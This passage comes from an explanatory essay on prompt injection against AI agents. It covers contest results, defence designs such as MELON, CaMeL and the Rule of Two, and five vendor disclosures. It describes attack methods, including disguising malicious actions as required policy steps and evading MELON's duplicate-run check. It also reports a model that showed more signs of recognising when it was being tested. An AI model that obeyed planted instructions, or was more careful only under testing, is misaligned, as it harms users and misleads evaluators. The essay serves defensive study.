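The filters included Model Armor, a commercial Google product. One of the prompting defences was spotlighting, which Microsoft uses to separate untrusted text, according to PYMNTS. So the study covers some defences that real products use, although it didn't attack the released versions of Copilot or Gemini.

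The successful attacks often looked harmless. One presented the malicious action as a step that company policy required before the user's task could proceed. Repeating the user's request did not stop this attack, because the model treated the action as part of that request. Such a message would also be hard for a filter to detect, as EchoLeak was for Microsoft's classifier.

MELON, the "secret knowledge" defence that reached 76%, runs the assistant twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a plain request to summarise the retrieved text. If the assistant takes the same action both times, the text probably caused it. Attackers who knew this added a sentence telling the model to act harmlessly if it was only summarising. Nassi and colleagues' untested proposal for Gemini also runs a request twice, but leaves the outside content out of the second run. The model wouldn't see the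 attackers' added sentence in that run, so this trick shouldn't work.

On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together broke every case. Anthropic also says that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks. These are reasons to be careful with scores that come only from an automated attacker.

Nasr and colleagues gave their automated attackers generous conditions. They assumed plenty of computing power and let attackers see each filter's confidence score, which someone attacking ChatGPT from outside cannot see. But human contestants broke the defences with limited feedback, so secrecy would not have protected the defences. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could fail, and did not measure how much an attacker would have to spend. They still think filters are worth having because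 they stop some unsophisticated attacks.

### A contest with 1.8 million attempts

The other large study from 2025, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and others, describes a contest held from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people competed for a share of $171,800 by attacking 22 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers, without knowing which model they were facing. The models included some that people were already using and several that hadn't been released yet.

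The organisers wrote 44 scenarios in which a model worked as an agent with simulated tools and a set of rules. In one, a shopping assistant had been told that its user was 14, and contestants had to trick it into buying a gun. They could type the attack themselves or hide it in material the agent would read. An AI judge decided whether each attack had worked, and human experts were available for appeals.

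Contestants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 of them, about 3.4%, succeeded. The study's headline rate is 12.7% because it divides the successes by user sessions, and a session could contain several attempts. Both rates are correct, so articles that cite different ones may be describing the same contest.

| Goal of the attack | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Leak confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
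| Produce prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Take a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All goals | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Indirect attacks succeeded almost five times as often as direct ones overall, and nearly nine times as often when the goal was to get an agent to do something forbidden. This fits the disclosures, in which text planted in emails and pages caused most of the thefts that relied on the model.

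The organisers then built a benchmark from 4,700 of the successful attacks and tested 19 models with it. A single attempt made the model break the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and within 10 attempts most models had failed in nearly all of them. Attacks that worked on a robust model tended to work on weaker ones too. More capable models were not reliably safer. The benchmark was hard by design, because every attack in it had already succeeded against at least one model, so the rates don't predict how often an ordinary email would succeed.

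### What changed in 2026

Newer models do much better on that benchmark. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that a single attack attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time against that model, compared with about 18% for Opus 4.6. The rate stayed near zero at 100 attempts, so the study's finding that almost every agent fails within 100 attempts is out of date for at least one model. Gray Swan and its partners replaced the benchmark because Claude models had nearly saturated it.

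Results on the replacement test have improved too. The rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. On OpenAI's version of the test, it fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra. Anthropic reports in its own card that, among its tests of agents, Opus 5 improved most on prompt injection. Not every developer had reached this level by July. In Anthropic's comparison, the best model from another company was Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5%.

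These gains are real, but most of the tests behind them use fixed attacks, and a good score on those can be a poor guide to how a model holds up against an attacker who adapts. Of the tests in the system cards, Anthropic's come closest to measuring this, because they use attackers that adapt, such as Shade and professional red-teamers. Those results deserve more weight than the benchmark scores, even when they look worse.

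### Five disclosures and the tests that came before them

For some disclosures, it is possible to compare the flaw with something the vendor had already tested or promised.

| Disclosure | Earlier test or promise | Why the flaw escaped |
|---|---|---|
| Forged commands to Claude for Chrome, 2026 | Anthropic had measured how often attacks through web pages misled Claude | Outside the tests' scope |
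| ChatGPT data sent out through DNS, fixed in February 2026 | OpenAI said the container could not make direct outbound requests | Outside the promise's wording |
| Gmail data passed between ChatGPT accounts, September 2026 | OpenAI gave accounts separate containers and tested connectors for prompt injection | A combination of features |
| Private chats exposed by a shared ChatGPT link, October 2026 | OpenAI ran previewed code in an isolated frame | A third-party component |
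| Memory planted through ChatGPT's Mac app, 2024 | OpenAI had checked picture addresses on its website since December 2023 | A later change: the memory feature |

The Claude case is the clearest because Anthropic had published its test results. Anthropic tested whether Claude would obey an attacker's text and reported a rate of 1%. LayerX instead forged commands that seemed to come from the user. The 1% rate could be accurate, but it didn't measure Claude's vulnerability to forged commands.

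A screenshot in Check Point Research's write-up of the DNS channel shows the container failing to reach the internet, so a tester who tried only an ordinary connection would have recorded a pass. OpenAI hasn't published the tests it ran, so outsiders can't tell why the channel was open.

The theft of Gmail data combined prompt injection with the shared package store. It happened despite GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect score on the connectors test, published that June. According to eSecurity Planet, the planted instruction arrived through the chat or a custom GPT, so a test that plants instructions in connected data wouldn't have covered it.

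The fault in the shared-link case was in MathLive's keyboard. OpenAI hasn't described how it tested the preview, so outsiders can't tell why its checks missed the fault. In the EchoLeak case, Microsoft had a classifier and a link filter in place but has published no tests, so outsiders can't tell whether it tried labelled links and missed the problem or never tried them.

Novelty does not clearly explain how any of the five vulnerabilities got past testing. Attackers had long used DNS to smuggle data, and Rehberger had already used images to steal chats. But five cases can't show how common each cause is, and a different selection could give a different mix.

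The comparison is also partly unfair to vendors, because a list of disclosures includes only flaws that testing missed or that the vendor hadn't yet fixed, so it will always make testing look bad. Flaws that vendors find and fix before release usually stay private. OpenAI's automated attacker found the email that made Atlas resign on a user's behalf, without a report from an outsider. Vendors could make the comparison fairer by publishing how many serious flaws they fixed before each release and how they found them.

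### Hardening, limits and outside testers

OpenAI says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully solved" and compares it to scams. In response, it keeps attacking its own models and training them on the results. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) argues that ordinary red teaming can't keep up with new models and that the latest models have already saturated the common tests. An automated attacker can improve along with the models it attacks.

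The fall from 27.0% to 8.5% on Gray Swan's attacks is good evidence that this works, because those attacks came from outside OpenAI. The 99.79% figure is weaker evidence, because OpenAI used its GPT-Red approach both to train Astra and to test it. The jailbreak test is a better check, because OpenAI took half of its fixed prompts from an attacker that it had kept out of training.

Resistance to attacks can also get worse. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) lists regressions in jailbreak resistance among its highlights, after which OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model is more careful during tests than in real use, its scores will overstate its safety. OpenAI's finding doesn't show that this happened with prompt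 injection, but it is a reason to test models in realistic settings.

Other researchers assume that the model will sometimes obey an attacker, so they try to limit what can happen next. CaMeL, a 2025 design, plans the steps of a task from the user's request alone, before reading any untrusted text. A separate model with no tools then reads that text, and ordinary software checks where each piece of data may go. An email could still give Nina the wrong time for dinner, but it couldn't add a step that sends her passport number to a stranger. Five of the people behind CaMeL also worked on *The Attacker Moves Second*.

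Meta's Rule of Two allows an agent working without human supervision only two of three things in one session: untrusted input, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the power to change things or communicate outside. This extends Willison's lethal trifecta to cover harmful changes as well as data theft. Microsoft's FIDES design tracks where information comes from and uses fixed rules to block it from going where it isn't allowed.

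Such limits make an assistant less useful. Nina's request about dinner requires her email, a stranger's website and a connection to the outside, so under the Rule of Two somebody would have to supervise it. CaMeL has trouble with tasks in which the next step depends on the contents of an email, such as "do whatever my landlord asks in his message". A company that handles medical files may accept these limits, but people who buy an assistant to save time may find them too restrictive.

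It matters whether software enforces a limit or the model is only told about it. OpenAI tested its models on workplace tasks with confusing instructions, with and without a written policy on when to ask the user first. The policy cut unwanted outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, which had a lower rate to begin with, it cut them only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and the rate of data leaks rose from 4.3% to 4.5%. These tests covered accidents, and no attacker tried to talk the model out of the policy.

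Software limits need testing too, as Check Point's bypass of Lockdown Mode showed. CaMeL wouldn't have stopped Parameter's shared-link attack, because that attack didn't involve the victim's assistant. For anything that can send out private data, software limits still deserve priority over further hardening, because an attacker can't get past them by rewording a message. But the vendor still has a lot of ordinary software to check.

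A third group wants more outsiders to test products before release. The 2025 contest shows this is practical, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped sponsor it and some of the models were unreleased. Vendors have reason to be cautious, because outside testers could leak a working attack or an unannounced feature, and they need time to work while competitors are releasing products.

The contest is also of limited relevance to the five disclosures because its participants attacked models with simulated tools, so they could never have found a faulty keyboard in ChatGPT's web page. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human attackers the details of any defences in the system. For a product like ChatGPT, that would mean access to the real containers, previews and connectors, and a list of the internal services they can reach.
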